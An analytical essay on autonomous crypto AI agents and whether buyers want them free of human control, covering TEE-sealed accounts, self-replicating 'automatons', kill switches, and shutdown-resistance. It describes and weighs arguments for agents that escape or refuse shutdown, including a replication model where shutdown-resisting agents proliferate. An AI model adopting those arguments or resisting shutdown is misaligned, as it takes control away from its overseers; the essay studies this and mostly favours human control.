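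The biggest problem with TEEs for anyone who wants an unstoppable agent is that they can be switched off. Computer security specialists distinguish confidentiality (nobody can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the program) and availability (the service is there when people need it). Allen and colleagues credit TEEs with the first two. They associate availability with blockchains, where many independent computers run the same program, and point out that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. But repeating every step of a large language model on every computer would take far too much computation, so the model has to run somewhere else. The owner of that machine can shut the agent down, even if he cannot see what it is doing.

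Whether an agent can be shut down can matter to a depositor as much as who controls the wallet key. If the only copy of the key is inside a machine that shuts down permanently, the money is safe from theft but nobody can recover it. A sensible design would let depositors withdraw through a program on the blockchain even when the agent is offline. They would then have most of the protection they wanted, even if the host could switch the agent off at any time.

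### How much protection the agents really had

Spore.fun is a good test because its builders took independence more seriously than most. After the project opened on 25 December 2024, each agent paid for its computing with the proceeds of its token, and people were supposed to watch, trade or vote on proposals without interfering in an agent's decisions. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collected 17,232 posts by its original agent and interviewed two of its core developers. Hu and Rong also worked on the interview study, so the two papers are not independent of each other.

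The rules also made an agent's survival depend on traders. An agent could reproduce if its token reached a total value of $500,000. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, for example 14 days, the agent would destroy itself and its remaining money would go into a common fund. A developer in the interview study described a slightly different version, in which the server stopped running an agent if its token's value fell for two weeks.

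By 18 May 2025, the original agent had thirteen descendants over four generations, all of them dead. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong say the family stopped growing because of outside pressures. Much of that pressure came from automated traders called snipers, which watched for a new agent's token and bought up the cheap early supply before ordinary buyers could.

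The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to keep the snipers out, and Hu and Rong report that the developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent. X could also suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. Token owners had some protection against a person who wanted to read the agent's keys, but very little against the people who ran the project.

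Other agents had less protection. Three interviewees who built such agents, and so had good reason to make them sound robust, told Hu and colleagues that removing an agent's support, such as its connection to outside services, would shut it down. One of them, a developer at a blockchain games studio, thought that an agent whose entire logic ran on a blockchain would be hard to stop, but that most existing agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". (An API is the connection a program uses to reach another company's service.)

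*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for its own operation and keep running without continued human involvement. It divides progress towards such an agent into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
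| 2 | Hold its own money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | People remove copies faster than it can make them |
| 4 | Change its own strategy, tools and code as conditions change | People must outpace an agent that adapts to their methods |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income over some period at least covers its expected costs. Qu and colleagues count five costs: running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that went wrong. They mention one agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and they cite a company's claim that its model can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, running the model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for the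 other costs. The two figures come from different systems, and the first comes from a LinkedIn post, so this only shows how narrow the margin could be.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought no agent had reached the top of the scale, but they expected that one could before long. They described Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial attempts. Automaton, sold as an agent that must earn enough to cover its own running costs, would belong at Level 2 if it did so. Most crypto agents had a single source of income, usually a memecoin. Qu and colleagues looked for agents that could support themselves through ordinary work and found a reported success rate of 2.5% on a set of realistic freelance jobs. That result is from 2025, and models have improved quickly since, so the rate is probably higher now.

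But a higher level on this scale would not necessarily help a depositor, because the scale measures independence from sponsors and hosts. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which every copy of an agent shares one wallet with the developer, and they expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear before fully independent ones. An agent like that could spread across a dozen hosts and be almost impossible for outsiders to shut down, while its developer could still empty the wallet. The depositor in the earlier example would be better off with a Level 2 agent whose wallet was properly sealed against the developer.

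The IC3 survey treats unstoppability as a possible danger of combining AI with crypto, not as a benefit to customers. Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, and they say the necessary abilities are emerging. They cite tests in which models could perform many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers but could not complete the whole process, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks. Newer models may do better. They consider how to find and stop such an agent on decentralised infrastructure an open research question.

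They also reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since whoever runs the servers can still switch it off. So if buyers in 2024 and 2025 were paying for protection from operators, most got little. People often pay for protection that turns out to be poor, so this doesn't refute the instrumental reading, but it suggests that few buyers checked how much protection they were getting.

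### A stop switch that no single person controls

If buyers wanted protection from the operator, they should be content with an agent that its depositors can stop together but the operator can't stop alone, and they might even prefer it. In the earlier example, sealing the wallet cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. But suppose it also meant that nobody could halt the agent if it malfunctioned or a swindler tricked it, and that this added a 10% chance of losing everything. The total risk would then be 15%, and someone depositing $1,000 should expect to lose $22.50, so he would stay away. If letting depositors vote to stop the agent reduced the extra risk from 10% to 2%, he should expect to gain $69.50, which would bring him back.

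Several builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed had similar protections in mind. One suggested human "counsellors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another described a group whose members would jointly approve an agent's upgrades or freeze the agent if necessary. Companies that store cryptocurrency for clients already share control using a method that Allen and colleagues describe, which splits a key among several people so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it.

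Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a trustless agent (one that people can use without trusting anybody in charge of it) because it leaves a human in control. That criticism is fair if the founder alone holds the switch, but much weaker if the depositors hold it jointly, since they wanted to avoid a single person acting against them. In the same paper, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for community safeguards and controls that people can reverse, so they may disagree only slightly with the idea of a jointly held switch.

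The outcome of a vote depends heavily on its rules and turnout. DAOs usually count votes by tokens, and an operator may own many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, the operator owns 300, and the holders of only 500, including the operator, vote. The operator then has a majority alone. The rules could instead require the support of more than half of all tokens, which the operator could not reach alone. But with the same turnout, even a unanimous vote to stop the agent would fail. Turnout in DAOs is often poor. Counting each wallet as one voter would be worse, since one person can own many wallets.

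Part of the answer is to treat stopping the agent differently from spending its money. Depositors lose a few days of trading if a small group pauses the agent by mistake, but they may lose all their money if a small group can redirect it. A low threshold for pausing the agent and a much higher one for changing its code or moving funds would suit most depositors, as long as they could still withdraw their own shares during a pause.

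Votes are also slow. One builder said that an attraction of agents is that nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction, but a bad trade at that hour would go through before a quorum could vote to stop it. Allen and colleagues suggest limits on how much an agent may spend, and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend it when it spends unusually fast. The depositors could then decide later whether to let it resume.

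Spore.fun already had a crude version of collective control. When people sold an agent's token, its price fell and the agent came closer to automatic shutdown. This was a poor way of voting, because a single large holder could swing the result and a seller might only have wanted their money back. Still, the buyers had put money into agents whose survival depended on other people's continued support, and the published design included the stop rule.

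A joint switch would not satisfy everyone with an instrumental motive. Some of the builders cared about censorship, and for a person who fears a government or a large platform more than the founder, any group of known voters is a problem because somebody can pressure them. Spreading the votes across several countries would help, but it would also make an emergency stop harder to arrange. This is a minor drawback for a depositor who mainly fears theft, and he would want a model that accepts shutdown so that the depositors' order works when they give it. A buyer who objects even to a switch that only he and his fellow depositors could use must be worried about those depositors, or about whoever can pressure them, unless he wants the agent to be free.

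## The case that some people want agents free of human control for their own sake

Some people say they want AI to be free, and not only as protection from a dishonest founder. They believe that a capable AI is, or could become, a being with its own purposes. They think controlling it would then be wrong, or at least a waste of something valuable, even if it were treated well, so they want the agent to be free from their own control too.

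Anyone can say they want agents free of human control, and saying so can be profitable when there is a token to sell. It is more useful to look at what people gave up for the idea and what they stood to gain. Three projects went far enough to be worth examining this way: TEE_HEE, Automaton and Truth Terminal.

### TEE_HEE, an agent with its own passwords

People from Flashbots and Nous Research, a company that develops open-weight models, made TEE_HEE, the agent in the "Set The Pet Rock Free" experiment. They were dissatisfied with agents like Truth Terminal because the operator can secretly write or delete posts. They compared watching one to watching a tightrope walker who is wearing safety ropes. Even an operator who promises to leave the account alone can't prove that he no longer knows the password.

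They solved this by having the program take over its own accounts from inside a TEE. The makers gave it the login details of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE. Then it logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address. It also removed any phone number and connected apps and ended every other session, so the makers could not get back in by claiming to have forgotten the password. Finally, the hardware signed a statement that included the account's name, and anyone could check the statement against the published code.

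The wallet was much easier because the program only had to generate a private key inside the TEE and never send it out. After that, TEE_HEE posted on X every 30 minutes.

The makers gave up control of the account for seven days, during which nobody else could post in TEE_HEE's name. They could still shut it down at any time, and they said so openly, noting that it ran on a single machine. After the seven days, the program printed the passwords to a log so that a person could recover the account or hand it to another AI. The language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting that company to pass the requests on faithfully.

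Of the three cases, TEE_HEE gives the least reason to suspect a financial motive. Its creators had less to gain than most people in this market. They said the experiment had no connection with any token, so they had none to sell. They did gain publicity and a working demonstration of a method that they hoped large platforms would make easier to use.

But most of their argument is about proof. They wanted an audience to know that a machine had written the posts, which doesn't necessarily mean they wanted the machine to be free of human control. Chess organisers search players for hidden phones to make sure the moves are their own, but can still stop the game. Someone who wants to be sure that no human is writing TEE_HEE's posts likewise has no reason to object if a human can shut the agent down.

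Near the end of the announcement, the makers describe AIs as genuine subjects with their own values and a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. This is a fairly direct statement of the intrinsic view, but it appears alongside jokes about thinking sand and a pet rock called Ralph, so it is hard to tell how seriously they meant it. Nothing they built gave the agent this right. They sealed its passwords but described no attempt to train the model to refuse anything, so if it would have accepted an order to stop before the experiment, it would presumably have accepted one during it.

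### Automaton, an agent that pays rent

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built the first AI that could earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* describes him as a Thiel Fellow, a recipient of a grant for young people who pursue their own projects instead of going to university. He predicted an internet used mostly by AI, which he called Web 4.0. According to ChainCatcher, his manifesto argued that AI is held back by a lack of permission rather than ability: ChatGPT waits for a user's prompt, and an agent can't rent a server by itself because the internet is built for human customers.

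Conway Research's *Automaton*, the guide that accompanies the code, defines an automaton as a "sovereign" agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. Under the same definition, an automaton that cannot pay stops existing.

A person starts an automaton by giving it a name and a first instruction. The program creates a wallet and an account with Wen's company, Conway, and then runs in a loop. The model reads a summary of its situation, including how much money it has left, and chooses an action. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result. As the money runs down, the program switches to a cheaper model, drops nonessential tasks and looks for any income it can find. It stops when the money runs out. An automaton that does well can rent another machine, put money in a new wallet and write the first instruction for a copy of itself.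 It can also edit its own code, although its creator can inspect every change.

Wen's project also has a constitution of three laws, which every copy inherits. The first forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically, and takes priority over the automaton's survival. The second requires the automaton to live by honest work and to "accept death" rather than break the first law. The third forbids deception, but adds that "Obedience to strangers is not a virtue."

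An automaton that followed these laws would not blackmail anyone to stay alive, which is an important protection. But none of the laws requires it to stop when its creator tells it to. The creator's "full audit rights" let him see what the automaton has done, but not stop it. Suppose an automaton earns its living from a newsletter, and its creator decides the newsletter is spam and orders it to shut down. The second law forbids spam, so if the model agrees with him, it should at least stop sending the newsletter. If the model thinks readers love the newsletter, the constitution gives it no reason to obey, whereas a corrigible model would shut down whether or not it agreed.

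The model might stop anyway, because its developer may have trained it to accept shutdown, and three laws in a text file do not remove that training. People can also change the laws. Conway Research calls them immutable, and the program is supposed to prevent an automaton from changing them, but the code's licence lets anyone modify it. A person could add a duty to stop, or delete the ban on harming people, before starting their own automaton.

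Wen seems to have given up little. He released the code for free, but automatons run on Conway Cloud, a service that sells them computing, and he was buying more servers for it. An automaton stops running if it can't keep paying for computing, so Wen was offering to sell agents he called sovereign something they couldn't run without. Conway could also cut them off, and so could the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini, three of the four models the guide lists. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, is an open-weight model, so an automaton could in principle run it elsewhere.

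Wen reportedly also received trading fees from a token called CONWAY. If so, he would have earned money from the excitement even if no automaton found a customer. The cloud business is better evidence of what he had to gain, because he advertised it himself.

Wen could sincerely want agents to be free of human control and also want to sell them computing, but his enthusiasm would look much the same if he mainly wanted the sales. More convincing evidence of sincerity would be a decision that lost him business, such as helping automatons move to a competitor's servers so that he could no longer switch them off.

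The people who started automatons might have been better evidence, because some of them paid for the computing. But a creator can tell the automaton in its first instruction to send him the profits. Someone who funded an automaton and asked for nothing back would come closer to showing that some people want such agents for their own sake, though he might just have been curious to see what it did.

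### Buterin's objection, and what Wen could answer

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, had argued for keeping humans in control. He replied to Wen on 19 February with a post that began "Bro, this is wrong," according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026).

One of his complaints was that automatons weren't sovereign, because they relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused Wen of encouraging people to ignore the kind of dependence on central companies that Ethereum exists to counter.

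Buterin's other complaint was that if agents really did become independent, this would lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which he said was bad for the world. Someone who uses an AI to write a program can run it, notice a mistake and ask for a correction within minutes, but an independent agent could repeat a mistake for months because its most reliable feedback is its wallet balance. Buterin thought that for now the result would be slop, meaning worthless content that solves nobody's problem, and that once AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, the same approach would maximise the risk of irreversible harm to humanity.

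He also objected on behalf of Ethereum. Its purpose, he wrote, was to free people, and it would be failing if it freed something else while people's own situation stayed the same or got worse. In January 2025 he had already contrasted independent, self-replicating artificial life with the kind of AI he wanted, which he called "mecha suits for the human mind". (A mecha suit is a machine from science fiction that a person wears to become stronger.)

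These complaints call for opposite remedies. Wen could answer the first by moving automatons to open-weight models and to computers that no single company owns. That would make them much closer to sovereign, but it would also lengthen the feedback distance that worried Buterin. So the second complaint is the one that bears on intrinsic demand. Hostility to central control is common in crypto, but it doesn't have to extend to human control of AI. Buterin, one of the best-known people in the industry, opposes central control and still wants humans to keep control of AI.

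Wen's design suggests how an automaton could get feedback. It stops running if nobody pays it, so its customers correct it by choosing whether to pay, and the constitution forbids it to earn money dishonestly. This is partly persuasive, because a baker also learns from what sells. But people who are harmed by an automaton's work without buying it can't correct it this way. Fraud can also bring in money for quite a while, and the model that has to recognise the fraud will stop running if it loses its income.

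Wen could also argue that independent agents are inevitable, since he expects AIs to outnumber human users of the internet by orders of magnitude. Buterin accepted that AI would grow rapidly regardless, but concluded that it was important to choose its direction rather than speed it up. They therefore disagree less about what will happen than about whether independent agents would be good.

### Truth Terminal's plan to own itself

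Andy Ayrey's plan for Truth Terminal is more legal than technical. In 2024 he wrote that he was looking after the bot's wallet until he could transfer it to a trust or something similar (ChainCatcher, *Truth Terminal Founder*). In January 2025 he announced a foundation with the power to hire staff and buy the chips that run AI models. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reported that Ayrey's goal for the year was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity", and that he hoped to set a healthy precedent for "all synthetic life". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* described the foundation as a short-term arrangement on the way to that goal.

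Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a guide that draws on an October 2025 BBC report, says that a planned non-profit called the Truth Collective will own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own things. The project's official roadmap still listed this structure as in progress, with legal personhood as a long-term aim.

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, yet directors run them and courts can dissolve them, so legal personhood would not by itself make Truth Terminal unstoppable. If the law changed, the bot could own its wallet while a trustee kept the power to switch it off, much as a child can own a house and still be under a guardian's authority. That would change if the law treated switching off an AI as something like killing a person, but the law could let an AI own property without going that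 far.

On paper, Ayrey gave up more than the other makers. The bot's holdings peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025, according to BBC figures from Dune, a blockchain data service. Ayrey had found that he was legally responsible for the wallet, and he said he would put it into a structure for the bot's benefit.

There are reasons to discount this sacrifice. Fans had sent the bot nearly all of the money, so spending it on himself would have ruined his reputation and perhaps landed him in court. Almost all of it was in memecoins, whose prices would have collapsed if he had tried to sell them all. He also kept much of the control over the money. In December 2024 he and other members of a council had to approve any transfer, and in January he and the bot's financial committee accepted a private offer for some of its Fartcoin, another memecoin, which strangers had launched after reading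 the bot's conversations.

Ayrey did well out of the project. He held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him. Assuming the usual Pump.fun supply of a billion coins, his holding would have been worth about $1.5 million at the token's peak. He said in 2024 that he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew so much about how the bot worked that it would have been unfair. Pirate Wires' *the first ai meme god* (2025), a sympathetic profile, includes a guess that he became a millionaire but gives no evidence. He also became famous and attracted investors to his research lab.

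He kept control over the bot's posts, a job he compared to looking after "a very poorly behaved dog". He told the BBC that if a draft looks harmful, he asks for more and picks the one that seems closest to what the AI wants. He says he asked it several times whether it supported GOAT before he approved the endorsement.

Ayrey's behaviour makes more sense if he sees himself as a guardian. He told CIP that Truth Terminal talks like a teenage boy but reasons like a toddler, and that people were making a lot of money from the output of what is basically a baby. A parent can sincerely want a child to be independent one day and still refuse to give a toddler that independence. Ayrey also warned that people risk believing these systems have a soul, and said that many users don't realise they are talking to a kind of mirror.

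The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer told the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them, and compared interest in Truth Terminal to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief. If he is right, Ayrey is choosing between drafts to satisfy wishes that do not exist. His project would still be sincere, and a sincere wish for an independent AI counts as demand even if it rests on a mistake. Ayrey is probably the best example of someone who cares about an AI's independence for its own sake, but he wanted it to come later, through a legal process, and kept the off switch in the meantime.

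### What the funders said they were paying for

Funders can have different motives from the people they fund. They may hope for a return, want to see what happens, want to support AI research outside the large laboratories, or want the AI to be free. The size of a payment is weak evidence of which motive a funder had.

Andreessen explained his $50,000 payment in October 2024, about three months after he sent it. DL News quoted him calling it a personal, unconditional research grant to both the bot and Ayrey. ChainCatcher's *a16z founder comments on the birth of GOAT* (2024) adds that he meant it to support independent AI research, thought the results were outstanding, and had no financial interest in GOAT.

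If one takes him at his word, this rules out a direct return, because an unconditional grant gives the donor no share in anything. Curiosity fits well, since it was a research grant and the podcast page that Horowitz and Andreessen published that month describes the bot's posts as original and often hilarious. The word "independent" could mean that he preferred research outside the big companies, though he may only have meant that Ayrey worked alone.

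Andreessen did not mention freeing the AI when he explained why he gave it money. He had earlier posted "FREE @truth_terminal", but Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* took his exchanges with the bot as tongue-in-cheek and argued that he knew he was paying Ayrey, its creator. The bot had told him that it wanted its own processor, further training, financial security and something for Ayrey. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, Andreessen had noticed the bot after Ayrey posted its plans for spending $5 million. The money he then gave went towards a list of practical needs, and none of it paid for removing Ayrey's control.

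His explanation also has a weakness, because by October the memecoin was soaring and a well-known investor had good reason to distance himself from it. Calling the gift a "research grant" was safer than saying he wanted to free the bot. Still, the gift doesn't show that he wanted the bot to be free, because his only words to that effect may have been a joke.

Commercial investments are even harder to interpret. The crypto investment firm Paradigm put money into Nous Research, and other investors backed the makers of Freysa, an agent that challenged the public to persuade it to give away its money. Two venture firms and a private backer also fund Ayrey's lab. Venture investors normally expect a return, and any of these backers might also have wanted open models or found the work interesting. Nous Research does far more than TEE_HEE, so Paradigm could have invested in it without caring about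 that project.

An investor's contract could provide better evidence. Suppose an investor accepts a smaller share of a company on condition that nobody, including himself, can ever make it shut down its agent. He has then given up equity for the agent's independence. If he also turned down a shutdown switch shared by all the users, it would be hard to argue that he only wanted protection from the founder.

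### Which beliefs call for a model that refuses to stop

TEE_HEE's makers worked on passwords, Wen on payments and Ayrey on legal ownership. None of them announced a plan to train a model to resist being stopped. Someone who sincerely believes AI should be free could still want such a model, depending on why they believe it.

The most direct reason to want AI agents free of human control is that they have interests of their own. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, argues that if AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them may be ethically untenable. The argument holds only if some AI can be wronged, and if controlling it for other people's benefit would wrong it, as it would wrong a human adult.

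The first step is hard to establish from what models write, because training shapes that too, as with Truth Terminal's lines about deletion. The second step does not follow from the first. People who take the interests of dogs and small children seriously still keep dogs on leads and hold children's hands near roads. Switching off an AI may also harm it less than killing harms an animal, since someone can keep the weights and restart the model. An AI's interests may therefore give it a claim to decent treatment, perhaps including a promise to save its weights, without giving it a claim to refuse shutdown.

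The case for refusal needs the stronger claim that the AI has a right to govern itself. Even if it has that right, retraining a model to liberate it could override its own wishes. Suppose a model says it is content to stop when its developer asks. Someone who retrains it to resist replaces its wishes with ones he prefers, which is what he accuses the developer of doing. He could reply that the developer brainwashed the model first, so its contentment doesn't count. But a language model gets all its dispositions from some kind of training, so there was no earlier, free version to restore.

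Some people may also want such agents because they think artificial life would be good to have in the world, whether or not any particular agent has rights. Wen described his project as the birth of superintelligent life, and Ayrey spoke of synthetic life. Someone might value a population of agents that live and reproduce by themselves the way they value a wild forest. They could accept some human control, since many forests have rangers, but if they value wildness, they would want the rangers to interfere as little as possible.

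He may also get agents that refuse to stop, even though he didn't ask for them. Suppose there are 100 agents, 90 that accept shutdown and 10 that don't, and people can stop them only by asking. Each month people ask half of each kind to stop, and then every surviving agent makes one copy of itself. The agents that accept shutdown fall from 90 to 45 and return to 90, while the other 10 become 20. After four months there are still 90 of the first kind, but 160 of the second. This happens only if the copies inherit the tendency to refuse, which they would not do if they all relied on the same company's model. If they do inherit it, a person who wants agents to reproduce freely is in effect choosing agents that resist shutdown.

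The last reason is distrust of whoever would hold the off switch. Pirate Wires complains that people in mainstream discussions assume a handful of San Francisco laboratories must tightly control AI. Many people who would never call an AI a person share that worry, and it is serious because a company that controlled very powerful models would have a great deal of power over everyone else. But sharing the switch among many people might address the worry, and so would a model that runs on a person's own computer and stops when that person says so. Only people who would object even to a switch nobody could misuse need the model itself to refuse to shut down, and their objection is not about who holds the switch.

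## What purchases and other evidence show about what people want

Most people who bought agent tokens never explained why, so researchers have to infer their reasons from what they did. Economists call this revealed preference. If a shopper takes a pear when she could have had an apple for the same price, she probably prefers pears. Her choice is better evidence than a survey answer because she gave up the apple.

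The method works only if the options differ in the one thing the economist wants to know about. Suppose the shop gives away a lottery ticket with every pear. The shopper may now be buying pears just to get the ticket. To find out whether she likes pears, the shop would have to sell them without the ticket, or see whether she still buys them after the draw. Someone who bought an agent token also got several things at once, including a chance to profit if its price rose.

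### Four reasons in one price

The most that a buyer would pay for one token is the sum of four parts:

R + S + P + F

R is what he expects to get by selling the token later. S is the value of any service the token gives him, such as cheaper access to an agent's market analysis. P is the value of any protection from the operator. F is what he would pay just for the agent to be free of human control, including his own. F can be negative, because someone who finds an unstoppable agent alarming would pay less for it.

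People buy when their own sum is above the market price and sell when it is below. The least keen holder is only just willing to keep his token, so his sum equals the price. An outsider can see the price but not any of the four parts of a person's sum.

Suppose two invented tokens, Finch and Wren, both trade at $1. Finch's holders hope to sell at a profit. Wren's holders mostly plan to keep their tokens because they like the idea of a free agent.

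| Part of the price | Finch | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Resale (R) | $0.93 | $0.25 |
| Service (S) | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Protection (P) | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| The agent's freedom (F) | $0.00 | $0.60 |
| Price | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A price-tracking site would list the two tokens as equals. If the boom ends and R falls to 3 cents for both, Finch drops to 10 cents and Wren only to 78 cents.

The price after a crash therefore sets an upper limit on F, as long as none of the other parts is negative. If a token falls to 10 cents, its least keen holder can't value the agent's freedom at 60 cents, but he may value it at nothing, as Finch's holders do.

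MOLT, a memecoin named after the agent discussion site Moltbook, is a real example in which two of the four parts were close to zero. ChainCatcher noted that the token had no role in governing the site, calling up agents or publishing posts, so it offered no obvious service or protection. Traders valued it at $93 million before it fell by 75%, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*. CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price* later showed it 99.81% below its peak, with a total value of about $209,000 and 29,270 holders. That is about $7 per holder, including any remaining hope of a rise and any fondness for the idea of agents with a society of their own, though some holders have probably forgotten that they own the token.

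A low token price limits what buyers paid for an agent's freedom, but some people may have wanted that freedom more than that. The price caps only what the least keen holder would have paid, because a devoted fan who would have paid $50 still pays the market price. People can also be glad that an agent is free without owning its token.

A high price can mislead in the opposite direction, because a speculator's R partly depends on what he imagines other people's F to be.

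### Tests that would tell the motives apart

Prices alone can't answer the question, so the table gives four situations in which people with different motives would behave differently. It also shows what to expect in each if most buyers had a particular motive.

| Situation | Buyers want to resell | Buyers want protection from the operator | Buyers want the agent to be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matched agents, one with a stop switch that its users share and one with no switch | They pay the same for both, unless one makes a better story | They pay more for the one with the shared switch | They pay more for the one with no switch |
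| News that a person controls the agent | The price falls if traders expect others to mind, and recovers if the story does | The price stays down if that person can take the money | The price stays down even if that person can only switch the agent off |
| An appeal for money to keep an agent without a token running | They give nothing | They give nothing, unless the agent holds their deposits | They give, and expect nothing back |
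| Rewards for taking part come to an end | They leave | They stay while their money is there | They stay and help to pay the bills |

People who want a service would keep paying for an agent as long as it was useful, and most would want to be able to stop it.

An experimenter could set up two trading agents with the same model, the same strategy and equally well sealed wallets. Depositors could stop the first by a vote, and nobody could stop the second. The experimenter would take deposits that nobody can resell, which removes R, and could then vary the returns. If a depositor accepts 12% a year from the agent nobody can stop when the other pays 15%, he gives up $30 a year on a deposit of $1,000 so that nobody, himself included, can stop it. He might do this because he fears the other voters rather than because he likes the agent, so the experimenter should also offer a switch that works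 only if the depositor himself agrees.

Neither Yu and colleagues' wallet study nor Shen and colleagues' token survey made this comparison. It would be hard to make with existing tokens, because agents that differ in who can stop them also differ in their promoters, launch dates and jokes.

The GOAT token provides the best real case of how a price responds to news of human control. On 20 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted a sentence about "grouops of meditating monks", and followers who thought an AI never misspells a word concluded a person was typing. GOAT fell by nearly 60% to $0.21 and then recovered to $0.39, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, instead reports a fall from $0.40 to $0.20 and a recovery to $0.33.

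Buyers sold on the rumour that a human wrote the agent's posts, which is a separate question from who could switch the agent off. They may have been paying for the absence of a human, but a speculator who didn't care who wrote the posts would also have sold, because he expected others to sell.

GOAT's recovery is better evidence of what buyers wanted than its fall. Andy Ayrey explained that language models predict the next piece of text, and that the bot's spelling got worse the more Twitter it read. He also disclosed that he controlled the bot's wallet. The price rose even though holders now knew this, and it peaked only later. That is hard to explain if many of them were paying for an agent free of human control. It doesn't rule out that they wanted protection against Ayrey selling his own GOAT, because he also promised not to sell any until he had published his plans, which would have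 reassured anyone who feared he was about to dump it. Blockworks doubted that the "average joe" cared at all about Ayrey's part in the posts.

GOAT's price also moved sharply without any scandal. Four days after the low, it fell by nearly 17% in a day, which The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) attributed to cooling interest. The fall after the typo was about three times as large, so the rumour probably mattered, but a single ordinary bad day is a poor baseline. A proper event study would collect many such disclosures, compare each token with similar ones over the same hours, and check whether the loss remained a month later.

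MOLT is a weaker case. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reported that developers and crypto influencers had spent a weekend sharing screenshots showing that people could tell their Moltbook agents exactly what to post. MOLT fell sharply that Monday, which fits the idea that buyers felt cheated. But CoinMarketCap dates MOLT's peak to Friday 30 January 2026, probably before the screenshots spread, and memecoins that rise sharply in a few days often collapse without any news.

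Someone who donates to an agent without a token gets nothing to resell, but may donate only because they enjoy its posts. A fundraiser could distinguish this motive from a desire for an agent that nobody can shut down by offering each donor a choice. A $10 gift might pay for four weeks of running time if a trustee can shut the agent down, or three weeks if nobody can. A donor who chooses three weeks gives up a week of running time to remove the off switch, which someone who only enjoyed the posts would have no reason to do.

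Marc Andreessen's $50,000 was a gift of this sort, but he attached no condition about who could switch Truth Terminal off, and one rich man's gift doesn't show what people in general want.

Ayan found that conversation on Moltbook continued after the rush for tokens, which is a partial test of whether interest outlasts the rewards. But people who ran agents on Moltbook could normally turn them off, so they had given up no control and may just have been curious. Spore.fun might have provided better data if its agents had outlived their tokens' popularity, but under its rules, any agent whose token did badly was shut down before its admirers had a chance to pay for it themselves. Hosting bills would be the most useful records. If, a year after the tokens became worthless, people were still paying for agents they couldn't stop, and were paying more readily than for similar agents they could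 stop, that would be good evidence of intrinsic demand.

### What people ask for when they have no token to sell

Another way to separate demand from speculation is to look at people who had no chance of profiting from crypto agents. Many people have protested against losing a model, downloaded one that its developer would not have approved of, or answered a survey about AI rights. These people want different things, although all of them might seem to side with AI against its makers.

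A woman who has talked to the same model every evening for a year might want the company to keep it available. She might want it to stop lecturing her and do what she asks. Or she might want it to be able to keep going when she herself tells it to stop.

She can have either of the first two wishes and still be happy with a model that accepts shutdown. If the company keeps the model available, she can keep using it and stop it whenever she likes. If the model obeys her more, she has more control over it than before. In both cases, she disagrees with the company about which of them is entitled to decide. Only the wish for a model that could refuse her own order to stop is a wish for the model itself to escape human control.

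### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The company then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o.

The largest study of them, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), collected 61,846 original posts from X in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu, an independent researcher, used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into categories. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 27,560 made some kind of demand.

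| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42.1% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves | 20.8% |
| Let users choose their model | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying its users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of humans, users or AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and a proper replacement | 11.6% |
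| Preserve the model for the long term, or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |

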